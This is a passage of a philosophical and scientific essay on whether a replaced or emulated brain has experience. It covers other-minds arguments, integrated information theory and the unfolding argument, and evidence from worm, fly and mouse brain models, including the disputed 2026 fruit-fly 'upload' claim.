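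The philosopher Alec Hyslop thinks the argument has to rely on the body. He warns against assuming that like effects have like causes, because another person's groans might have a purely physical cause. It is safer to assume that like causes have like effects. Hyslop's own brain states cause his feelings, so similar brain states in other people should cause similar feelings.

Human brains resemble one another in material, cells, chemistry and wiring, so nobody has to say which similarities matter when comparing ordinary people. An emulation may share a brain's pattern of connections but none of its material. Whether its states count as "like causes" depends on which of these features produces experience. Nobody can work that out from their own case, because the features have always occurred together there.

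### Explaining what people do

Critics have long complained that Mill generalises from a single case. Philosophy Talk's *The Problem of Other Minds* compares this with seeing a box of tissues on the front seat of one car and concluding that every other car on the motorway has one. Finding an engine in one car and concluding that the others have engines is different, because the engine explains why the car moves, and the other cars are moving too.

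Robert Pargetter defended belief in other minds in this way in 1984. Scientists believe in electrons, which nobody can see, because electrons explain what people can see. Mental states likewise explain behaviour, and Pargetter finds the other explanations implausible. These include God working everyone else like puppets, Pargetter being the only person whose behaviour comes from mental states, and other people having mental states of an entirely different kind from his.

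These alternatives are less far-fetched for a replacement brain. Engineers did build it to behave as it does, and if they trained it on the patient's recorded answers, that training explains its answers whether or not it has experience. The patient may also be the only person in the city with a silicon brain, so treating him as an exception would no longer be arbitrary. And the new material might have changed the quality of his experience.

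An engineer could explain everything an emulation says by tracing its program, without mentioning experience. This does not show that the emulation has no experience, since a neuroscientist with enough data could explain the original's words just as completely by tracing his neurons. But it does make it harder to argue for experience from behaviour alone. Andrew Melnyk argued in 1994 that outward behaviour cannot justify belief in another mind unless the observer also draws on her own case. The wife would then have to decide, as in Hyslop's argument, which similarities between her brain and the device matter.

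The car comparison has the same weakness. Someone who found a petrol engine under her own bonnet would be right to think that something powers every other car, but she would be wrong to assume they all have petrol engines if one of them were electric.

### Behaviour as a criterion

Some followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein think these arguments treat behaviour as the wrong kind of evidence. A wet pavement is a symptom of rain, because people have learned that the two go together, whereas drops of water falling from clouds are a criterion of rain, because that is what "rain" means. On this view, crying and clutching a hurt knee are criteria of pain. Children learn the word by applying it to people who behave like this, so they do not first have to discover that the behaviour and the feeling go together.

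Treating behaviour as a criterion for pain seems to help the replaced patient most, since his behaviour has not changed. How much it helps depends on whether further evidence can overrule a criterion. Crispin Wright thinks it can. He holds that a speaker can reasonably say a man is in pain if the man meets the criteria and the speaker knows of nothing that would defeat the claim. Finding out that the man is an actor would defeat it. People have never had to agree on whether finding a silicon brain would also defeat it, and how we now use the word "pain" may not settle the question.

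John McDowell thinks a genuine criterion guarantees the thing it is a criterion for. He allows for mistakes by distinguishing behaviour that really expresses pain from behaviour that only appears to. If the patient's groans really express pain, his wife can know that he is in pain just by hearing them. But groans of both kinds can sound exactly alike, so the clinic has no test that can tell them apart.

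Fred Dretske thinks a wife can see that her husband Tom is angry if he would not look that way to her unless he were angry. She may meet this condition when a stranger does not, because she knows Tom well. However, she learned to read him while he had his original brain, and replacing it could break the link between his feelings and his face. Dretske also thinks people can know what somebody feels but can only presuppose that he is a being with feelings. The wife's skill could therefore help her notice that Tom was angrier after the replacement, but she could not use it to establish whether he felt anything.

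### Common ancestry and copying

In 2000 the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober argued that one person's own case can be evidence about others because common ancestry can link them. In an invented example, wincing can come from either of two mechanisms, one with pain and one without. An ancestor of Ann and Ben was equally likely to have had either, and each of them has a 95 per cent chance of having the ancestor's mechanism. Ann then has a 90.5 per cent chance of having the painful mechanism if Ben has it, and a 9.5 per cent chance if he does not. When she finds that her own wincing comes with pain, the odds that Ben's does too rise about 9.5-fold. If their family lines had come to wince independently, her discovery would leave the odds unchanged.

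A replacement has no biological ancestors, but an emulation built from a scan inherits whatever the scan recorded of the patient's brain. If the engineers copied his connections accurately, the fact that his brain used a particular circuit is good evidence that the emulation uses it too. It is no evidence about anything they left out, such as the chemistry that worried Egan's narrator. Software trained on his messages inherits only his words, which many different mechanisms could produce.

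| Who or what is behaving | Same living material | Reason to expect the same organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | Yes | Common ancestry |
| Patient with one implant | Nearly all | Most of the brain is still the original |
| Emulation built from a scan | No | The scan, as far as it went |
| Software trained on his answers | No | None beyond the matching answers |

A scanned patient's family would therefore have good reason to think that his mind is organised as it was before, but they would still not know whether organisation is enough for experience.

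### Commander Data

Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, argues that nobody knows what evidence could settle whether a creature physically unlike humans has experience at all. He calls this the harder problem, to distinguish it from the hard problem of explaining why a particular brain state goes with one experience rather than another, or with none.

Block's example is Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*. His version of Data matches people in all the causes and effects of mental states that common sense recognises. For instance, damage puts Data into a state that makes him moan. Data need not match people in details that only psychologists know, such as how much stronger a sensation must become before anyone notices the difference. The mechanisms behind his states share with human brains only what a toaster also shares with them.

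Data's resemblance to people is a reason to think he is conscious, but Block thinks further discoveries could cancel that reason. Suppose Data's equivalent of pain used the mechanism that regulates the pituitary gland in people, which works without any experience. He would behave exactly as before, but there would be less reason to think he felt anything. Block describes Data's brain in a way that rules out such discoveries. He adds that a fundamentally different brain is not enough by itself to justify believing that Data lacks experience. This leaves no adequate ground for believing either that Data is conscious or that he isn't, and Block thinks nobody has any idea what such a ground would be.

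The science of consciousness has to start from people and from animals with similar brains. If researchers found that human experience always involves a certain neural rhythm, they might reasonably credit a silicon creature with experience if it had the same rhythm. If another creature lacked the rhythm, they could not tell whether the rhythm is necessary for experience or is just how humans come to have it. To find out, they would need to study conscious creatures without the rhythm, but they would first have to know which creatures without it are conscious.

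Block argues that even if experience helps to cause human behaviour, the same behaviour in Data could have a different cause. He compares two computers that carry out the same computations, one using electricity and the other using fluid in pipes. The fluid drives the second computer, but it doesn't follow that the first contains fluid.

Searle suggested to Block that the question is still empirical, because if he were the device, he would know whether he was conscious. Block replies that this does not make the question testable in any ordinary sense. A patient considering the operation could not rely on finding out afterwards either, because if the replacement had no experience, nobody would be there to discover that.

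An emulation that reproduces every neuron's causal role has much more in common with a brain than Data does. Block recognises a scientific kind of functionalism that identifies experience with a role described by psychology or neuroscience. Under such a theory, an emulation could be conscious even if Data was not. But researchers would have developed the theory by studying human brains, in which the roles and the living material always occur together. They would still need a reason to think that the roles alone were enough for experience.

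The argument is aimed at people who think that experience is something real beyond function and who also expect it to have a scientific nature. Someone who thinks that having experience just means functioning in the right way can say that Data is conscious and see no further problem.

### The same behaviour without feedback

Some neuroscientists think that experience depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, not on how the system behaves. Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how integrated a system's causal structure is. Φ is zero in a feedforward network, where signals travel in only one direction, so according to IIT such a network has no experience. Similarly, according to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and experience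 begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones.

The two-state machine that tracked whether it had read an odd or even number of ones shows how to remove feedback without changing behaviour. After each digit, the machine feeds its state back into itself. An engineer could instead put four units in a row. The first reads the first digit and passes its result to the second, which combines it with the second digit, and so on. Given 1011, the row prints 1101, as the machine did, but no signal returns to a unit it has left.

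The row has to be as long as the input. If a network the size of a brain updated itself a thousand times a second, an hour of conversation would need 3.6 million copies in a row. If each copy took up the volume of a brain, they would all fit into two Olympic swimming pools, whereas Block's lookup table would not fit in the universe. Doubling the length of the conversation only doubles the number of copies, so Shieber's calculation does not rule out such a row. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) describes another way to remove the feedback, which does not make the system larger.

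In *The Unfolding Argument* (2019), Doerig, Schurger and colleagues use this possibility to argue from four premises against all theories that tie experience to causal structure.

1. Scientists study consciousness with physical measurements that ultimately rest on people's reports.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a feedforward one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and the reverse is also true.
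3. Apart from looking inside, no experiment can tell the two apart.
4. Scientists can't assume in advance that a particular kind of brain activity indicates experience, because that is what they are trying to find out.

If the feedforward network is conscious, feedback is not necessary for consciousness, and a theory such as IIT is false. If defenders of the theory deny that the network is conscious, no experiment could support the denial, because the network gives every report that the conscious one gives.

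Doerig and colleagues imagine surgeons replacing the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant sends the rest of the brain the same signals as before, so the patient still says that the rain is music to his ears. According to a theory that says experience requires feedback, he may no longer hear the rain. He resembles Joe in Chalmers's fading argument, except that the implant's parts do not affect one another as the neurons did.

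The content of experience can also differ from what a system reports. Suppose a feedforward network outputs "I see a cat". An engineer adds a device with feedback whose structure, according to IIT, amounts to smelling ham. She then adds another feedforward part that cancels the device's effect on the signal. The system still outputs "I see a cat", but IIT implies that it is smelling ham.

Theories that identify experience with a function avoid the problem. In global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. A feedforward network can do this by copying the information from each layer to the next, so that other processes can read it at any point.

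### Whether the inside can count as evidence

Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) accept that behaviour cannot show whether a system is conscious. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three simple systems that are equally good at counting eight coins and then opening a gate. According to the theory, the two with feedback can support experience, though one has a lower Φ than the other, while the third is feedforward and so cannot be conscious.

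They object instead to how Doerig and colleagues restrict the evidence. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, defend the study of causal structure against what they see as behaviourist assumptions. According to a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), they think it is fair to give a human more credit than a sealed box because scientists know something about what is inside the human. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, also reject some of the argument's assumptions and the rules for consciousness research that Doerig and colleagues draw from it.

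These critics have a point about the fourth premise. Scientists can look for the brain activity that accompanies reported experience in healthy people, whose reports nobody seriously doubts, and then use that activity as evidence in other cases. This is harder to do for a replacement. Doerig and colleagues suggest that brains use feedback because it saves energy and space in the skull. Φ might then be a good sign of consciousness in people even if IIT is false. If function and causal structure vary together in every human brain, studies of human brains will not show which of them matters for consciousness in a device that has only one.

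In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022), three of the original authors raise another objection. IIT begins with axioms about what experience is like, which its supporters draw from their own experience. But if the theory is true, a system's reports can be completely detached from its experience, as with the cat and the ham. The three authors argue that people could then not trust even reports of their own experience, which would undermine the axioms. A defender could reply that human reports are reliable, even if an engineer could build a system whose reports were not. The clinic would then want to know whether its replacement was more like the human or the engineer's system, and the replacement's own reports could not show this.

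### Exchanging one system for another

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, extend the argument well beyond feedback. They describe the usual test of a theory of consciousness as using the theory to predict a person's experience from brain data, then comparing that prediction with what the experimenter infers from the person's report. If the two disagree, the theory fails the test.

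Suppose a woman looks at a picture and says that she sees a cat, and the theory correctly predicts from a scan of her brain that she sees one. The experimenter then replaces her with a device that gives the same report but works differently inside. From a scan of the device, the theory predicts that it sees a dog. The report has not changed, so the experimenter still infers that the device sees a cat, and the theory fails.

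For their general result, Kleiner and Hoel assume that a theory makes at least two incompatible predictions, and that data about a system's internal workings can vary freely while its reports stay the same. They prove that an exchange like this is then possible for every report, so either the theory is false or the experimenter's way of inferring experience from reports is always wrong.

A theory could avoid this problem by making its predictions depend strictly on subjects' reports. Its predictions would then always agree with the experimenter's inferences, but no experiment could count against it. One example is the theory that anything that acts conscious is conscious. A clinic that adopted this theory could declare every patient who acted conscious to be conscious, but only because it had decided to count that behaviour as consciousness.

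The proof assumes that a report means the same whoever gives it. An experimenter who infers an experience of a cat from the woman's words must infer the same from the device's words. Someone who thinks that Block's lookup table has no experience would reject this assumption and say that the table's report was wrong and the theory right. This is a reasonable defence of a theory, but it takes for granted which reports to trust, which is the point in dispute when a mind has been replaced. Ganesh (2020) instead argues in *C-WARS* that a broad class of functionalist theories is immune to such exchanges.

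In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) argues that most functionalist theories are vulnerable because an experimenter can swap programs as well as machines. Every computable function has a shortest program that computes it, even if nobody knows how to find it. If a theory makes different predictions for this program and the original, Hoel counts the theory as falsified, because the two programs behave identically. If the theory makes the same prediction for every program that computes the function, its predictions depend only on inputs and outputs, and Hoel considers it trivial.

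A theory that ties experience to the procedure could distinguish between the two programs in Flanagan's example, one ending in + n and the other in + (2n − n), but no output would confirm that the theory was right. However, Hoel's argument makes the same assumption about reports as the earlier proof. A functionalist who cares about inner workings can say that the shorter program does not carry out the functions that matter, so its reports of experience should not be believed.

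Hoel thinks that a theory based on continual learning could avoid both problems. He cites recent work by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues, who found that a fixed feedforward network cannot replace every network that changes as it learns. His argument is mainly directed at today's language models, which do not keep learning in this way once they are in use. How well learning protects a theory seems to depend on which replacements the experimenter may make. A fixed network that received a person's entire history as input each time could in principle give the same answers as a learner over any limited period.

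If Hoel is right that experience requires continual learning, an emulation whose connections never changed after the scan would have no experience. The patient's family might well discover this, because he would have trouble forming lasting memories. Learning well would not prove that he had experience, since Hoel proposes the link only as a hypothesis.

### Two verdicts on one emulation

Functionalists and supporters of IIT could agree on everything an emulation will ever say or do and still disagree about whether it has experience. Functionalists hold that it does if its parts play the same causal roles as the brain's. Under IIT, only physical causes matter, so, as SelfAwarePatterns points out, software cannot substitute for physical causal structure. A simulated neuron is a pattern of numbers in a computer's memory, so whether the emulation has experience depends on how the computer's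 circuits affect one another. Those circuits may not be richly connected even if the simulated neurons are.

Under IIT, the choice of hardware therefore matters a great deal. If surgeons replaced each neuron with a chip and connected the chips as the neurons had been, the feedback would remain, and the patient might have much the same experience as before. If they instead ran the same model on an ordinary computer, he might have little or no experience.

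| Replacement | Functionalism | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Chips connected as the neurons were | Experience, if the roles match | Experience is possible |
| Emulation on an ordinary computer | Experience, if the roles match | Little or none |
| Feedforward implant for hearing | Depends on how finely the roles must match | None in the implant itself |

Functionalists disagree about the last case because they disagree about which roles matter. If the only role that matters is making sounds available to the rest of the brain, the implant fills it. If the roles of single neurons also matter, the implant leaves some of them unfilled, and the patient may have lost something even on a functionalist view.

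To convince a functionalist, the clinic would have to show that the emulation's parts influence one another as the neurons did. Behaviour is useful evidence of this, because a wrong answer may reveal a role that the engineers failed to copy. Some functionalists rely heavily on behaviour. Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, proposes that for many mental functions, such as planning and expressing preferences, every necessary part is visible in behaviour. But Zhao also requires an imitation's inner structure to correspond to what it imitates, and concedes that the proposal is least plausible for experience.

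A supporter of IIT would try to estimate Φ from a diagram of the hardware. The patient's conversation would not affect the estimate. According to IIT, a device might talk exactly like the patient and have no inner life, or talk nonsense and have a rich one.

The patient's testimony cannot settle their disagreement, because both expect him to say he is vividly aware of the room. Even a lifetime of such statements would be equally likely under either theory.

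Transferring the emulation overnight from an ordinary computer to chips connected like a brain would not help either. If integrated information theory (IIT) is true, the patient might wake with experience for the first time, but he would still say that nothing had changed.

*Is Mind-Uploading Possible?* (Brown, 2024) defends functionalism and concludes that people could have some confidence that an upload has experience, although an outsider seems unable to observe it. That confidence would come from the arguments for functionalism, since the tests would show only that the upload functions as the brain did. A patient who found both functionalism and IIT credible could improve his chances of still having experience by choosing physical chips that keep the brain's connections. Both theories allow that he might then have experience, but someone who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious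 would still advise against the chips.

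## Evidence from inside the system

Anyone who reads Flanagan's program can see that its sixth answer will break the pattern of the first five. Looking inside a device can also reveal a stored table of answers or a lock that testers might need a million tries to open. In each case, inspection rules out a mechanism that would have passed the same tests.

The inspector still has to recognise what she finds. A large emulation consists of an enormous number of stored values, and none of them is labelled "hates Sarah". Recordings from the original brain would help, because she could then look for differences between the brain and the emulation without knowing what any of the values mean. But she can compare only what was recorded, and nobody can pause a living brain and read everything in it, as engineers can with an emulation.

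### Emulation as a claim about mechanism

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation. They describe a system by its state, x, which changes at each step according to a rule f, and by a rule g that turns the state into output:

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

Here I is the input and O the output. A second system, with its own state and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts in a matching state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It is an emulation only if it also has the same internal rule, so that F equals f once the two systems' states are paired one to one. Simulation is therefore close to weak equivalence, and emulation to strong equivalence. Without the requirement that the internal rules match, a cleverly chosen output rule G could produce the right behaviour from the wrong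 internal states.

This definition is too strict for a brain, since even three neurons can form a chaotic system. But brains work despite considerable noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than that noise.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the same distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, whereas an emulation of the writer would find the memory or report that it was missing.

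Sandberg and Bostrom also list degrees of success. An emulation could show the ordinary activity of a brain, such as sleeping and waking, or the full range of human behaviour, or the characteristics of one particular person. To meet the last standard, it must keep most of the person's memories and skills and resemble his brain more closely than any other. A clinic would need a stricter standard, because E.V.R. might well have met this one after his operation. He still had his memory and was surely more like his former self than like anybody else.

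### How much detail a copy needs

The engineers first have to choose which features of the brain to copy. Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail. The first three treat whole regions or populations of neurons as units, and the last includes quantum effects. Most of the levels in between appear below, with rough figures for a human brain.

| Level | What the model adds | Items to keep track of |
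|---|---|---|
| 4 | The firing of single neurons and the state of each connection | 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in small parts of each cell | 10¹⁶ |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10¹⁸ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active | 10¹⁹ |
| 8 | How proteins join together | 10²⁰ |
| 10 | The position of every molecule | 10²⁵ |

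A copy can safely leave out the lower levels only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A computer has it because small changes in a chip's currents do not alter the ones and zeros, so an engineer can copy what the computer does without copying the currents. In turbulent water, however, nobody can predict the large swirls without simulating the small ones. If brains lack scale separation at every level, emulation is impossible.

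Nobody knows where the separation lies. In an informal poll at a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most participants thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought that early emulations might need some elements of levels 8 and 9. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed. This is a reason to copy individual neurons, but it doesn't show whether an emulation must also copy the molecules inside them.

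In *Everything and More*, Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues that a connectome, a wiring diagram of the neurons, is very unlikely to be enough to reproduce a mind. It omits hormones, as well as serotonin, dopamine and many other neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how neurons work and can switch a whole circuit on or off. A drug can make someone calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, probably without altering any connections, so people with the same wiring can be in very different states of mind. Mandelbaum concludes that either experience depends on living tissue, or the functions that matter lie below the level of neurons, in which case engineers would have to copy far more than enthusiasts expect.

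This is a strong objection to copying the wiring alone. It is weaker against an emulation at level 6, which already includes neurotransmitter concentrations, though the engineers would have to measure them. The drug example shows that a copy needs the brain's chemical state at one moment and the rules by which chemicals alter neurons. Those rules might be much the same in everybody, so the engineers could perhaps learn them from other brains instead of the patient's.

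### Recording, predicting and interfering

Once the engineers have chosen a level, they need recordings of the original brain at work. They must make these while it is alive, because mapping every connection means slicing it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have not yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. They have come closest with young zebrafish, at about 80 per cent, and the roundworm *C. elegans*, at about half.

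The engineers fit the model to part of the recordings and use it to predict the rest. Even if the predictions are good, several different mechanisms could have produced the recordings. For example, if two neurons, A and B, always fire together, A may excite B through a synapse (the junction where one neuron passes signals to another), A may release a chemical that drifts across to B, or a third, unrecorded neuron may excite them both.

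| Mechanism | A and B fire together | Stimulating A makes B fire | They still fire together after a cut between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A excites B through a synapse | Yes | Yes | No |
| A excites B with a drifting chemical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C excites both | Yes | No | Yes |

A model built on any of these mechanisms could predict the withheld recordings perfectly. Stimulation rules out the third, and damage distinguishes the other two. The engineers therefore need to stimulate and silence neurons in the original, do the same in the emulation, and compare the results. These are perturbation tests like the ones on crabs, except that the experimenter can target single cells.

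In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the head of the worm *C. elegans* while recording the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from what would be expected from the wiring, because some signals travelled outside the synapses. These direct measurements support Mandelbaum's objection, though worms may depend on such signals more than people do.

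A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, which make roughly 20 billion pairs if each direction of signalling is counted separately. Only about 0.01 per cent of these pairs share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues propose testing only those, about two million pairs. Testing them one at a time, at ten seconds each, would take nearly eight months. At the same rate, the 10¹⁵ connections in a human brain would take more than 300 million years, so even with methods that test many connections at once, a clinic could test only a tiny sample. Limiting the tests to connected pairs also assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on one another, which is often false in the worm.

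### A worm, a fly and part of a mouse

Zanichelli and colleagues review models of several animals. Four of them show how differently researchers go about the comparison.

| Model | What it contains | What the researchers compared | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm (Zhao, 2024) | 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, and a body with 96 muscles | Activity across the network, and zigzag movement | The other neurons and most behaviours |
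| Fly brain (Shiu, 2024) | More than 127,400 neurons from one wiring map | 164 predictions, mainly about feeding and grooming | Gap junctions, spontaneous firing and most neuromodulation |
| Mouse visual cortex (Billeh, 2020) | About 52,000 detailed neurons and 179,000 simple ones | Firing rates and preferences for lines at certain angles | The rest of the brain, and a measured wiring map |
| Mouse visual cortex (Wang, 2025) | A network trained on recordings of about 67,000 neurons | Responses to films it had not met in training | The wiring |

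In BAAIWorm, the electrical behaviour of five kinds of neuron was checked against measurements from real cells, and the settings of the others were inferred. The connections were then adjusted until the network's activity resembled recordings from the worm. The mean squared error between the model's correlations and the worm's was 0.076, a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is a fairly loose match, given that the model was adjusted to produce it. When connections were removed, the model no longer moved forward properly. This result would be better evidence if it were compared with the effect of the same damage in a living worm.

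Simeon and colleagues left out the worm's biology. They pooled recordings from 284 worms, trained ordinary neural networks on the first half of each recording, and used them to predict the second half. The best networks stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. The researchers don't claim to have copied the worm's mechanism, so their success suggests that predicting withheld activity doesn't prove a model is an emulation.

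The fly model is more impressive because there was little room to fit it to the data. Shiu and colleagues took the connections from a map of a fly's brain and gave every neuron the same simple rule. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The researchers fitted only one number, the strength per synapse, using a known response to sugar. They then predicted which neurons would respond to various tastes and touches, and what would happen if certain cells were silenced or activated. The predictions matched results from real flies in 91 per cent of 164 comparisons.

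The 164 predictions mostly concern two circuits that biologists already knew well, so the figure is little evidence about the rest of the brain. It also doesn't show whether an individual can be copied, because the fly that supplied the wiring was dead and all the comparisons used other flies. Even genetically identical flies differ in lasting ways, such as whether they tend to turn left or right. Researchers could record that tendency in a living fly, map its brain and see whether a model built from the map turned the same way. They would need to repeat the test with many flies, because a guess would be right half the time.

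Zanichelli and colleagues describe two other fly models that combine behaviour with evidence from inside the brain. Lappalainen and colleagues built a model from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion in film clips. The simulated neurons developed several response patterns that biologists had already found in the real ones, such as responding to movement in one direction. Cowley and colleagues had much less information about wiring. They silenced 23 types of visual neuron, one type at a time, in courting males, and trained a model to reproduce how each loss changed the male's behaviour. When they later recorded from five of these types, the model's units had a correlation of only 0.35 with the real neurons, so even behavioural data from systematic silencing only loosely constrained the model's internal activity.

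Billeh and colleagues built their model of a mouse brain circuit from many separate measurements and adjusted its connections until the firing matched recordings. In 2023 Rimehaug and colleagues checked the same model against another measurement, the pattern of electric current flowing into and out of cells at different depths, and it did not match. To fix this, they had to change the strengths of some connections and add feedback from other areas. The model's neurons had fired at suitable rates even though some of its circuitry was wrong.

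Wang and colleagues, by contrast, did not use the wiring. They trained a network on 900 minutes of recordings, and it predicted how a mouse's neurons would respond to unfamiliar films. Its units also had preferences for angle and position like those of the real neurons. The network predicts the responses of single cells well, but it is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, because its parts do not influence one another as the mouse's neurons do.

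### The fly that a company said it had uploaded

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, the chief executive of Eon Systems, announced that his company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a simulated fly moving in a virtual world. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" and that its brain needed only the map of connections, their strengths, which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple firing rule.

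Those are the ingredients of Shiu's model, which Andregg credits. Shiu and colleagues also obtained a figure of 91 per cent, in tests that involved no simulated body. If Andregg's number comes from those tests, it describes how well the brain model predicted the results of feeding and grooming experiments, not how closely the fly in the video behaved like a real one.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an independent commentary, explains that Eon had joined existing models of a fly's brain and body. The brain model seemed to lack the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so it was unclear how the model could control the legs. After Eon published its method, some neuroscientists accused the company of misleading the public.

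Two weeks after the announcement, other researchers produced what they called a digital sphinx. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that a network based on the wiring of a nematode worm could operate the digital body of a fly. A worm has no legs or wings, and a reviewer of *The digital sphinx* for the journal *eLife* describes the model as deliberately absurd. The reviewer also says that it imitated natural fly behaviour convincingly after enough trial-and-error training. The training evidently compensated for the wrong brain, much as a well-chosen output rule can compensate for the wrong internal states.

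The sphinx is a good reason to disregard lifelike movement as evidence that a brain model is correct. It doesn't weaken Shiu's 164 comparisons, because nobody trained a body to behave well in those. It also doesn't show how much of the movement in Eon's video came from the brain model. Someone could test that by scrambling the model's connections and checking whether the fly still moved equally well.

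Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* asks researchers to agree on definitions and success criteria for particular kinds of emulation, and on how to check them. Such agreement would have helped here, since "uploaded" could mean that the company had copied either a wiring map or a fly.

In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (September 2026) announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. A model based on this map could include the nerve cord, whose absence critics had noted, but it would still need recordings to show what the mapped neurons do.

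### Devices joined to living circuits

Researchers have replaced small parts of nervous systems with devices. In 2000 Attila Szűcs and colleagues reported an electronic neuron, an analogue circuit that imitates the firing of the neurons that produce the lobster's pyloric rhythm. They connected it to living neurons so that signals passed both ways. When the living neurons had lost their normal rhythm, adding the electronic one restored it.

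The rhythm came back whether the electronic neuron's own firing was regular or irregular, so a tester who measured only the rhythm could not have told which kind of device was in the circuit. She would have had to disconnect the device and record it alone.

Theodore Berger, Robert Hampson and their colleagues have worked on a replacement for part of the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. One of its regions, CA3, sends signals to another, CA1. They recorded both regions while rats did a memory task, then built a mathematical model that predicted CA1's activity from CA3's. In 2011 they reported that when a drug suppressed the normal signals, stimulating the rats' CA1 with patterns from the model improved their memory. In 2018 they reported a version for epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients' scores on memory tasks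 rose by roughly a third.

The model's predictions can be checked against recorded activity, which gives evidence from inside the system. The memory scores measure how well a patient remembers pictures, which could improve even if the device encoded them quite differently from his own cells. His hippocampus was also still in place and working, so the experiment tested an aid to the original tissue rather than a full replacement.

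### Checking the tools of inspection

The tools used to look inside a system can make mistakes. Sandberg and Bostrom recommend testing them on artificial data. A program generates a network of neurons whose connections are all known, then produces images like those a microscope would take of slices of it. Engineers run their reconstruction software on these images and count the connections it gets wrong. A clinic could use this test to estimate how often its scanner would miss a connection. But the artificial tissue may lack the stains, tears and tangles of a real brain, which would make the estimate less reliable.

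Language models are a harder case because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and the written steps may not be what produces the answer. Researchers can alter a step and see whether the answer changes. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that no detector based only on such interventions and the responses to them can distinguish reasoning that produces an answer from reasoning that merely accompanies it, if both respond identically to every intervention. This follows almost directly from how the paper sets up the problem, but it shows that intervening on a system does not always reveal its mechanism.

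Mohammad and colleagues built a detector that tracks a model's internal activity as it reasons. They tested it on 14,996 pieces of reasoning, checking whether its verdicts stayed the same after changes that should not matter, such as rewording. It scored 0.72 on their measure, against 0.67 for the best single rival and 0.71 for a combination of four detectors. However, it gave no verdict on 51 per cent of the cases, and the researchers found no reliable difference between it and a combination that judged the same share of cases.

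Some existing detectors also read part of a model's internal activity, so this was not a clean comparison of inside and outside evidence. It does show how much the inspector's tool can vary. More than 80 per cent of the disagreement between verdicts came from the random numbers used to train the detectors and run the tests. An inspector with full access to an emulation could therefore reach a different verdict simply by retraining her software, so a clinic would have to repeat each inspection before relying on it.

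### The levels nobody recorded

Rimehaug's group found the fault in the mouse model because they measured currents as well as firing. If they had measured only firing rates, the match would have looked complete. In the same way, a match at any lower level could hide a fault at the level below it.

The recordings are coarse. In one large study, researchers followed about 150 neurons in the heads of freely moving worms by imaging calcium, which rises when a neuron is active. They took 1.7 readings a second for 16 minutes per worm, less than a thousandth of its two-week life. A cell firing steadily and one firing in short bursts could give much the same readings. In the mouse brain, chemists have found between 500 and 850 peptides, many of which carry signals, but only a few have sensors that work in living animals.

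An unrecorded level of detail may not matter if the brain has scale separation there, meaning that larger-scale activity doesn't depend on the details at that level. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing this by running models of the same tissue at different levels of detail. If removing the proteins from a detailed model changes nothing at the level of neurons, even under simulated drugs or fever, engineers have some reason to leave proteins out of later models. But this test compares models only with each other. If biologists have not yet discovered some process, both models will omit it, and comparing them won't show whether it matters.

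There is much less evidence for people. Recordings of single human neurons come from hospital patients and cover extremely small parts of the brain. The largest map of human tissue that shows individual synapses covers about a cubic millimetre, and by 2025 researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain impossible for the foreseeable future. They want researchers to learn from worms, fish and flies how a neuron's structure determines what it does, and then apply what they learn to maps of larger brains.

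A clinic that followed this plan would have a detailed map of its patient's brain but would infer most of the brain's activity from rules that worked in other animals. It could test those rules only on the few hundred or few thousand of his neurons that electrodes can reach. If the rules did not hold for some of his other neurons, the emulation would be wrong about them, and the clinic would have no recordings to reveal the error.

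## How far the combined evidence can raise confidence

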